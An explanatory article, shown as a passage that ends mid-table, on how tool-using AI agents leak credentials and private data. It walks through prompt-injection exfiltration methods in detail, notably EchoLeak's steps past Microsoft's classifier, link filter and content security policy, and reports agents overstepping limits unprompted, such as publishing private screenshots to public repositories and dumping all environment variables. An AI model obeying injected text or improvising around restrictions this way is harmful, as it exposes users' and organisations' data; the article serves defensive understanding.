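# Data leakage from language models with access to sensitive systems, especially in the cloud

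## What can a language model reach once it is given tools?

A language model without tools can reveal only what its users type into it and what it learned in training. Since about 2023, developers have connected models to places where people and organisations keep information, such as file systems, mailboxes, databases, server logs and cloud accounts. In this setting, data leakage means that sensitive data from one of these places reaches a person, system or stored record that the task did not require it to reach. Attackers sometimes cause this, but it often happens without one.

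Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on the task. A support assistant can pass a customer's address to a courier without leaking it, but putting the same address in a debugging log that forty engineers can open is a leak, even if none of them ever looks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same test to credentials, which are data that proves identity to a system, such as a password or an access token. It counts as a leak any exposure to a recipient or channel that the software's stated function neither declares nor requires. This test resembles contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) applies to language models. Under that theory, whether a flow of data is appropriate depends on the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of data and the terms on which it is shared.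 Any such test is hard to apply to open-ended tasks, because nobody can say exactly how much email an assistant needs to read when a user asks it to "sort out my inbox".

### Leaked data and memorised data

Much of the research on privacy in language models concerns a different problem, in which models recite their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard measurement. Researchers take 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 verbatim. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, add that such a success is little evidence of memorization unless the model does markedly worse on comparable text it never saw in training. In their extreme case, they put a passage in the prompt and told the model to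 repeat it. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training corpus is public, repeated training passages and unseen passages at equal rates because it was copying from the prompt.

A model that reads a password in a configuration file and repeats it is doing the same kind of copying. It copies the password from its context window, which is all the text the model receives at one step, including earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. Cleaning the training data therefore gives no protection, and a key created this morning is as exposed as an old one. Research has mostly focused on other risks. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 2.0% with the risks of agents.

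### One step of an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, read their results and act again. A tool is a function that the model can ask its host program, the ordinary software around it, to run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

1. The host program sends the model the engineer's question, together with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes.
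2. The model returns a structured request, say, to read a particular log file. Nothing has yet happened on the machine.
3. The host program reads the file, using its own account and permissions.
4. The host program adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the model everything again: the question, the request and the result.
5. The model returns either another request, which starts the cycle over, or an answer.

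Access happens at the third step, where the operating system checks only the account of the host program. If that account can open the payroll folder, a request for it succeeds, whether the model made the request because the engineer wanted it, because it guessed a wrong path, or because a line in the log file led it there. An instruction such as "do not open payroll files" changes how likely the model is to make the request, but removing the account's permission makes the request fail. The host program can also inspect a request and refuse to run it, so the model can reach whatever the host program's permissions allow, except what its code refuses.

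The model's provider hosts some tools itself. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, where the model may call tools and receive their results several times before the customer's program receives anything.

The fourth step matters as much for leakage, because the whole log enters the context window, including lines that have nothing to do with backups. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where the text can then be copied. Later tool calls can also send it elsewhere. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a pattern in which an agent reads a file with one tool and fills in an e-mail with another, including private material from the file that the user never meant to send.

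In 20 realistic tasks, *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained at least one sensitive item that the task did not need. Even the best combination, GPT-4o with an added privacy instruction, over-shared in more than a third of its calls. The task set is small and GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to current systems. Agents can also take in more data than they need, which *PrivacyPeek* (2026) audits with 1,182 test cases, five tools for reading or inspecting data, and three for recording or sending it. Data that an agent reads unnecessarily has reached its context window, and every party that handles that window, even before the agent sends anything.

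Many host programs now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each external system sits behind a "server" that offers tools in a uniform format. Under the specification, the host keeps the full conversation and is responsible for permissions and consent (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Architecture*). A calendar server therefore cannot access the contents of a database server, but the host's context window contains output from both.

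### What the tools return

An agent for programming or system administration typically has tools that read the state of a machine. Office assistants have tools for mail and documents. Their ordinary output looks roughly like this:

| What the tool reads | What it normally returns | Credentials that turn up there |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) | Service addresses, file paths, switches | API keys, database passwords, encryption keys |
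| Configuration files | Connection settings, account names | Cloud keys, database logins, private keys |
| Process list | Running programs and the commands that started them | Passwords that someone typed as part of a command |
| Logs | Errors, requests, user identifiers | Access tokens, keys in debugging output |
| Database rows | Customer records, orders, messages | Session tokens, keys that customers have stored |
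| Mail | Correspondence, attachments | Password-reset links, logins that colleagues have shared |

Credentials are usually kept in environment variables and configuration files, because programs look for them there. Credentials found elsewhere are mostly there by accident, but they are not rare. Mireshghallah and Li cite a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which researchers found open to the public in January 2025. It held over a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys.

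Chen and colleagues sort the credentials that agents handle into nine types. API keys and cloud credentials, OAuth tokens (which let an application act for a user within a stated scope) and database logins give access to remote services. Passwords, private keys for secure connections and encryption keys protect machines and stored data. The other three are session tokens (which keep a user logged in), webhook secrets (which prove that an automated message is genuine) and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Most of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy.

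Credentials differ from other private data because they can give access to further data. Unlike a leaked invoice, a leaked database password lets anyone who can connect to the database access everything the password unlocks. For the same reason, an agent can often reach more than its own permissions suggest. If its account can read only one configuration file, but that file contains a key, the agent can use the key to reach a system on which it has no account.

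### What cloud hosting adds

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing on shared machines to many customers, called tenants. A program that runs there needs its own credentials to open storage or call other services. The older method is an access key, which the developer stores with the program and which, according to AWS, does not expire. The newer method is a temporary credential. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, it lasts from a few minutes to several hours, after which the provider rejects it.

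Temporary credentials come from an execution role, the cloud identity the code runs under, and carry that role's permissions. Google calls the equivalent a service account. The program collects the credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that only software on the machine can reach. AWS introduced this arrangement so that customers would not have to write keys into their programs. On an ordinary AWS machine, every application can get the credentials, and AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new ones are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. A stolen copy expires within hours, but code that stays on the machine can keep collecting new ones.

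This arrangement is tolerable for conventional software because the owner chose the code, but an agent may run code that a model wrote seconds earlier. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation for Amazon's agent-hosting service, warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" (the virtual machine that AWS sets up for the agent) can obtain the role's credentials. It advises giving the role only the permissions that the task needs (least privilege), and never more than the users who can invoke the agent have themselves. All the cases in which agents at named cloud providers exposed these credentials start from this design.

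A hosted agent also multiplies the parties that handle the data:

```
CUSTOMER          files, mailbox, database, cloud account
    |                 request and data go down, answer comes back
AGENT VENDOR      host program: runs the tools, holds credentials,
    |             stores the conversation
    |                 context window goes down, text or tool call
    |                 comes back
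MODEL PROVIDER    runs the language model

CLOUD PROVIDER    supplies the machines under the agent vendor, often
                  under the model provider too: execution role,
                  metadata service, disks, logs
```

One company may hold several of these positions. The customer deals mainly with the vendor and sees little of the layers below. Mireshghallah and Li point out that developers of such applications could share their users' inputs and outputs with OpenAI in return for free usage, and that the people concerned typically had no way to know. The execution role normally belongs to the vendor. If one role serves all of the vendor's tenants, it must be able to read every tenant's data, and only the vendor's own code keeps that data separate.

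### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection can make a model act for someone other than its user. It is text that the model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to instruct it, and it is indirect when the text arrives in data the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. A database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process marks the recruiter's sentence as a command and the candidate's as data.

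Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat. Text hidden from the user on an open web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also foresaw the case that matters most for leakage, in which an assistant reads a stranger's e-mail, follows the instructions in it, gathers personal data and e-mails it out.

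Computer security calls the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost. Hardy observed that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler that permission. An agent that summarises mail can go wrong in the same way once someone gives it a tool for sending mail.

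*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, a program that opens a file on a Unix system presents no credential for that file; the request succeeds or fails according to the permissions of the account running the program. Chen and colleagues apply the term to agent skills, add-on modules that in many frameworks inherit every environment variable, configuration file and network connection of the program that loads them.

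Hardy's remedy was to replace the file name with a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user could then have directed output only to files they could already write to. This works because a compiler receives the file name in a separate field. A model has no such field, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw within the model. The program around the model can still restrict which tools the agent has and what they are allowed to do. If it does not, he rates the impact of a successful injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker were given those tools directly.

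## How do secrets leak when nobody is attacking?

An agent can leak a password while doing exactly what its user asked. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a payment service cannot reach its database. The service takes the database's address from an environment variable, so the agent runs a command that prints every variable the service receives. One of the sixty lines of output holds the address, with a mistyped port number, and the agent points out the mistake. Other lines hold the database password, the key to a payment company's API and the key that encrypts customer records. The developer corrects the port, and the service starts.

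By then the password may exist in six new places:

| Copy | How it arises | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The host program adds the command's output to the conversation | The host program and the model provider's servers, at every later step |
| Transcript | The host program saves the session so that the developer can resume it | Any program running under the developer's account, or the agent vendor if it hosts the session |
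| Model provider's log | The provider may keep requests for a time to investigate faults or abuse | Provider staff with access to the logs |
| Tracing tool | The team records model calls and tool results for debugging | Everyone with a login to the tool, and the company that runs it |
| Generated report | The agent quotes the output as evidence in a ticket or incident summary | Everyone who can open the ticket |
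| Memory | The agent saves notes about the service for later sessions | Later sessions, possibly for other users, and anyone who can open the file |

The first two copies arise in almost every session. Whether the other four do depends on how the team has set up its tools and on its contract with the provider, which may rule out logging. The host program resends the conversation with each request to the model, so if a password enters the conversation after the third of twenty requests, the program sends it to the provider seventeen times.

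A transcript can be more useful to a thief than the variables themselves. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes a tool for security testers who simulate intrusions. It searches a developer's machine for files left by coding agents. These files collect activity that would otherwise be spread across several applications, and can reveal what the user was working on and which other systems the machine can reach. In the payment example, anyone who opens the transcript finds the password next to an explanation of which database it unlocks.

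When an agent stores a secret in memory, the secret carries over into sessions unrelated to the original fault. *How AI agents are leaking your secrets* (2026), a talk abstract from the Australian Cyber Conference, presents findings from BreachClaw, a system that since March 2026 has scanned public sources for secrets leaked by agents. The abstract lists plaintext credentials in memory files, secrets that users pasted into conversations, and configuration files that agents published without being asked.

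No single party can delete all six copies. The developer can remove the transcript and the memory note, but has no access to the provider's logs. Replacing the password would make every copy useless, but the session looked successful, so nobody sees a reason to replace it. The agent needed only one of the sixty variables and could have requested just that one.

### Saved commands and instruction files

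Coding agents can also leak secrets through the files they create. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer for permission before it runs a command and offers not to ask again. If the developer accepts, it saves the approved command in a settings file inside the project folder. If the command contains a password, the file will too, and anyone who later publishes the folder will expose it.

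Apiiro, a security company, searched for credentials leaked this way on GitHub, the main site where developers share code. It found 2,539 in 1,994 public repositories (project folders with their full history), according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). The breakdown is less certain because the reports differ. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 in older versions, shared settings and stored chat transcripts. Those add up to 2,282, not 2,539, and The Hacker News gives 1,122 as the number of copies of the file, not the number of secrets.

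A security professional writing at ironPeak describes approving commands after half a second's glance and only later noticing the settings file in the repository's history, with database passwords and API keys in it. The file can spread further if the developer turns the project into a software package. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, cites a warning from researchers at the AI security company Lakera that packaging tools for several programming languages select files by what is in the folder. Everyone who downloads the package then receives the settings file. At the time, nobody had publicly documented widespread automated theft from these files.

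Developers sometimes give an agent a secret deliberately. Many projects now contain an instruction file, which tells an agent how to work on the code. Radware's *The New .env* examined repositories that exposed a credential through such a file, and in two-thirds of them the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware, which sells security products, concludes that developers paste in a live key to make the agent work, even when they keep keys out of everything else. The exposed credentials included logins for production databases.

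A private file can leave the machine through settings synchronisation. The security vendor Netwrix gives the example of Cline, a coding agent that runs inside the editor VS Code and keeps its tool server settings in an unencrypted file. If the user has set VS Code to synchronise settings between computers, it uploads this file and any credentials in it to GitHub's cloud. Both programs are working as designed, and the user may have turned on synchronisation years before installing Cline.

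### Debug output in agent skills

Chen and colleagues measured how often agent skills expose credentials. Each skill combines a text file of instructions with scripts. The agent framework puts the instructions into the context window, and the model runs the scripts as they direct. The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, on February 12, 2026, drew a random tenth of it and narrowed the sample in stages:

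| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---:|
| Whole marketplace | 170,226 |
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Text or code handles credentials in a suspicious way | 3,156 |
| Suspicious behaviour when run in a sandbox | 1,427 |
| Reviewers confirm a leak | 520 |

The first filter looked for words and patterns typical of credentials. It kept a skill if the text mentioned doing something with credentials, such as sending or logging them, or if the code passed them to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. It also kept skills whose text contained phrases typical of prompt injection or social engineering.

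The researchers then ran each of the 3,156 candidates with Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. They put mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and, where the skill called for them, its documented login settings. Every mock credential carried a marker unique to that skill, so any leak could be traced. Each skill ran three times with an ordinary request based on its own description, and three times with hostile instructions hidden in material it had to read. A skill went on to human review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

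Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do. They cleared 907 skills, because credentials are often meant to be sent to a declared service. They classed 437 of the remaining 520 as careless and 83 as malicious. The 520 skills made up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 issues.

Carelessly written skills accounted for 1,371 of those 1,708 issues. In 1,007 cases, the skill exposed secrets at runtime through printed output or similar means. That is 73.5% of the issues in carelessly written skills and 59% of all issues. Another 249 issues were credentials written directly into code or documentation, and 110 came from passing credentials in unsafe places, such as the command that starts a program. The last five were secrets left on disk. One skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private key to a temporary folder that any account can read on most Unix systems.

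Printing is the main way secrets leak because agents have changed where printed text goes. Developers print values to check them while writing a script. Those lines normally appear in a terminal that only the developer is watching, so forgetting to remove them does little harm. An agent framework captures the same lines, known as standard output, and adds them to the context window so that the model can see what the script did. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token for the user's account and the token for renewing that access. Anyone able to question the agent could then ask it to show the tokens.

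Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.6% of leaked credentials are "immediately exploitable", but the figure is the share of skills that leaked a credential through at least one channel while running (466 of 520). The researchers used mock credentials for these runs, so the percentage does not measure how many real keys would have given access to a real account. They describe the other 54 skills as having credentials in their code but no leak at runtime. This is puzzling, because only skills that behaved suspiciously at runtime reached the reviewers.

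They also describe the 466 as leaking during normal execution, but their run counts suggest a milder problem. Of the 520 skills, 237 qualified only through the hostile runs and leaked in at most one of three ordinary ones. The other 283 leaked consistently in ordinary use, but 83 of those were malicious. The remaining 200, or 1.2% of the sample, leaked repeatedly through carelessness alone, with no attacker present. This is a better measure of accidental leakage than 3.1%.

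Secrets written into code proved hard to remove. Other developers can make independent copies of a repository, called forks, which do not change when the owner deletes a key from the original. After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the code, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. A key deleted from the original also keeps working until the service that issued it revokes it.

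In about 72% of the cases with credentials in the code, the commit messages (developers' notes on each saved change) mentioned an AI assistant. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that coding assistants spread insecure habits. But they give no matching figure for clean skills, and people who write add-ons for coding agents probably use coding agents for most of their work.

Most of the study's technical limits would cause it to miss leaks. The keyword search excluded 8,343 skills, almost half the sample, before the researchers ran anything. Detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it could not follow a credential once a script had copied it into another variable. Each sandbox run lasted at most two minutes, too short for some code to activate. The true rate on SkillsMP may therefore be higher than the study found, though judging what counts as careless is partly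 subjective. Rates on other marketplaces may differ, and the study counts a skill that nobody installs the same as a popular one.

### Improvised solutions

A script with a forgotten print statement tends to leak in the same way each time. An agent can also leak in ways that nobody programmed, when it works around an obstacle on its own.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar in November, describes a leak that involved no attacker. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and the leaked data included production passwords and access tokens for human-resources data. The assistant admitted the leak, but the admission is weak evidence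 by itself because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text. The record of its tool calls shows more reliably what it did.

The repetition happens because a new session starts with an empty context window, so yesterday's warning has no effect unless someone has stored it where the agent will read it. TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer AI Scout, which *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had described a month earlier as a product that shows companies which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff are using. The case therefore probably comes from NordLayer, which sells a remedy for this kind of problem, and it is little evidence of how often other assistants behave this way.

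There is much more evidence for a leak of screenshots that the security company Glow disclosed on September 29, 2026. In Glow's *PixelLeak*, Yoni Gottesman and Noam Kesten report finding more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the exact number at 343. Glow, which calls itself "The Endpoint AI Company", sells to the kind of organisation that would worry about this finding.

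The cause was that GitHub's tools gave coding agents no way to show private images in a review. When developers change how a page looks, reviewers want to see before-and-after pictures. A person can attach them through GitHub's website, but agents work through a text-based command line, which could not attach images. Linking to an image in a private repository does not work either, because GitHub's image service fetches it without logging in. Agents got around both problems by creating a public repository and linking to the images there.

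Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5. The researchers asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and show the result. In its reasoning, the agent decided that reviewers had to see the images and that the project had to contain only the game's single file. A new public repository met both conditions. The agent had noted that the project was private, but it treated this as a technical reason why the images would not load.

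The images exposed more than unfinished designs. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen published images of a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. The practice could also spread between agents. Agents at one software vendor began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every task. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

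Company security teams were unlikely to notice the leaks. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's personal username, outside the company's own pages. Scanners for leaked secrets read text, so they miss a customer's name in a picture. Around a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for review. At several large organisations, the agent had found and chosen gitshot itself. Some of the exposure therefore comes from an unsafe tool that people could also have chosen. Glow counted the leaks it could find and does not estimate how many agents faced the same obstacle and stopped.

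An agent can cause a leak without touching the data. In March 2026, Meta confirmed that an internal agent had given an engineer faulty guidance (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*). The engineer followed it and, for about two hours, exposed a large volume of company and user data to employees who would not normally have had access. Tighter permissions for the agent would not have prevented the leak, because the engineer made the change using their own permissions.

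Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera, which sells data security, included damage of any kind, so the total is not a count of leaks.

### How often does it happen?

LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which frontier models acting as agents in business settings had violation rates of up to 51%. The models failed to separate information that was useful for the task from information that was inappropriate in the context. More capable models leaked more, possibly because they find more material and include more of it in their answers.

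The 51% is the worst result in the test, and it covers scenarios where sensitive material was within the agent's reach. The higher rates in *ToolMinimize* are the share of individual tool calls that contained something unnecessary. Neither measures the chance that an ordinary working session leaks a password. But both tests found that leakage is common, even without hostile text, when a task puts private data the agent needs next to private data it doesn't need.

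The largest set of field data on these leaks concerns code. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, searches public GitHub commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project's files. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found secrets in about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, twice the baseline. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) gives that baseline as 1.5% of all commits.

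Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a plausible way for a coding agent to leak a key. An agent that has to connect a program to an outside service opens the project's settings file to find the key's name, which also brings the live key into its context window. When the agent later writes a configuration file or a test, it may insert the real key instead of a placeholder. A human reviewer could catch this, but has less time to do so when an agent writes and commits code quickly.

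Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, concludes that credentials leak about twice as often when an agent helped to write the code as when people wrote it alone. The data do not support a conclusion that strong. GitGuardian compared commits that named Claude Code as co-author with all public commits, and the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the agent:

- **Size.** The rate is per commit. If commits made with an agent contain more lines, each has more places for a secret.
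- **Type of project.** People may use Claude Code more often for programs that call outside services and need keys. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% in 2025, according to SC Media.
- **Experience.** The number of developers active on public GitHub grew at twice its usual rate in 2025, as GitGuardian notes, and newcomers may make more mistakes with or without an agent.
- **Labelling.** Developers can remove the co-author line, which moves some AI-assisted commits into the group that counts as ordinary.

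A fairer comparison would follow the same developers on similar projects, with and without an agent, and count secrets per line of code. Until someone does that, the doubling is a reason for concern about how people work with these tools, but only weak evidence that the tools cause it.

GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before and its largest yearly increase so far. But the number of commits it scanned grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Agents may have increased the total mainly by helping people publish more code.

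Old leaks add to the problem because owners often don't revoke exposed credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested a set of leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

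## How does an attacker make the model hand over data?

An attacker can steal data through an agent without having an account on any system the agent reads. They only need to get text into the agent's context window and have a place to receive the data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together make this theft possible. The agent can read private data, it can be exposed to text that an attacker controls, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

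Suppose an assistant can read a company's payroll folder, summarise incoming mail and open web pages. A stranger sends an e-mail telling it to look up the directors' salaries and open an address on the stranger's web server with the figures added to it. The assistant does so, and the stranger reads the salaries in the server's log. Any one of three restrictions would prevent this theft even if the model obeyed every instruction it read, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Without access to the payroll folder, the assistant would have no salaries to send. If it never read mail from strangers, it would not receive the instruction. If it had no way to send anything out, the salaries might appear in the summary, but only the user would see them.

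Removing one condition works only if the agent as a whole lacks it. A user who connects a mail tool from one supplier and a web tool from another can create an agent that meets all the conditions, even if neither supplier made a mistake. Willison thinks the Model Context Protocol encourages such combinations. A single tool can also meet all the conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues (problem reports) that strangers had filed, open private repositories and publish changes. Other kinds of harm also remain possible after one condition is removed. An agent that cannot send data may still follow instructions in a stranger's e-mail to delete files.

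In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison considers the outgoing channel generally the easiest condition to remove. Private data is often the reason for having the agent, and untrusted text can reach it in many ways. When the security company Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak access tokens, Cursor's maker advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content, which Willison calls "pretty difficult". He also lists 14 products in which he had seen such attacks work, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by closing the channel rather than making the model resist the attack.

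### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own documents and messages. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one e-mail. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and puts the relevant passages into the context window. This search supplies the private data, and it also supplies the untrusted content, because a mailbox contains mail from outside. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got from there to a working theft:

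1. Microsoft ran a classifier to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the e-mail through.
2. The e-mail could do nothing until a question caused Copilot to retrieve it. The researchers therefore made it long, with sections that posed as guides to common subjects such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Each section repeated the instructions, so many different questions could bring them up.
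3. The instructions asked for the most sensitive information in the context and had the model write it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only one way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for formatting. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and links in that form survived.
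5. A link needs someone to click it, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request contains the full address, including the stolen data.
6. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

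The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image. The e-mail also included a request that its "recipient" not mention it, and Copilot did not list the e-mail among its sources.

EchoLeak was "zero-click" in that the victim did not have to open the e-mail or follow a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the e-mail. The attacker could then obtain anything in the context window, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had retrieved, so the amount stolen depended partly on what the victim had asked about.

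Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It published its advisory on June 11 and reported no known exploitation. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Less is public about how the fix works. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that Copilot now strips embedded images and links whose addresses are given separately from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict external communication in certain contexts. They worked from published accounts and ran no tests.

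Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's list. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or the attacker could obtain only very limited data.

### How the data gets out

The last three steps of EchoLeak all concern the outgoing channel, and researchers have since found many other such channels. They differ in what carries the data and in what has to happen before the data reaches the attacker.

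| Channel | What carries the data | What completes the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The image's web address | The browser requests the image when it displays the answer |
| Link in an answer | The page's web address | The user clicks |
| Web fetch | The address that the agent opens | The agent's own tool sends the request |
| Write to a shared place | A comment, form entry or uploaded file | The attacker reads it there later |
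| Message | The text, or the address of an image inside it | The mail system delivers the message, or a mail program displays it |

Restricting the domains from which images may load closes the first channel only if every domain on the list is safe. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce assistant still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered it, planted instructions through a public form for prospective customers, and received customer data in their server logs. In January 2026, Willison described a similar attack on the mail assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from the Google Docs domain. Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data submitted through a URL, so an attacker could collect the contents of dozens of emails in their own form.

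To keep Claude from adding private data to web addresses, Anthropic let it fetch only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used the third route to learn a user's name, employer and home city. His site posed as a login check and offered one link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the answers by following one link after another. Every address existed in advance, but Claude's choice of link revealed up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per page. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links inside fetched pages.

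A fetch can also bypass a company's monitoring. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, an e-mail with hidden text caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a connected Gmail account and open a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its machines may show no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Even looking up a site's name through the Domain Name System (DNS) can carry data out.

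An agent that can write only to its own user can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and the emails could contain images from outside sites. When the user opened such an email, the image request could send the attacker a OneDrive link that let anyone download a whole file without logging in.

Restricting an agent to approved domains also doesn't prevent theft if the attacker has an account on one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own API. The security company PromptArmor gave the agent an attacker's API key and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes another demonstration, in which work tickets and internal documents reached an attacker's server despite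 the customer's organisation-wide controls on web search.

### Instructions in system logs

Attackers can put text in logs as well as in e-mail, although logs look safer because an organisation's own software writes them. An error message usually includes the input that caused the error, so anyone who can make a web form fail can add text to the log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what agents do when they find such text while investigating a fault.

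Shah wrote 42 records, such as log entries and error reports, and stored them in AWS. Ten were harmless controls, and 32 contained an attack. The disguised attacks resembled routine repair notes, with a permission error followed by a "resolution" that cited an invented procedure number. Some attacks were meant to copy data out, and others were meant to widen an account's permissions, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code. The results therefore measure hijacking in general, not only data theft.

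Shah ran every attack five times against each of eight models under each of three system prompts, which gives 160 trials for each combination of model and prompt. The "active" prompt let the agent investigate and fix problems, the "passive" one told it to report problems without fixing them, and the third pushed it to carry out any fix it found. The test program intercepted every command, so none ran. Shah counted a trial as a hijack when the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

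| Model | Hijacked, active prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Dangerous command on harmless logs, active prompt | Hijacked, passive prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
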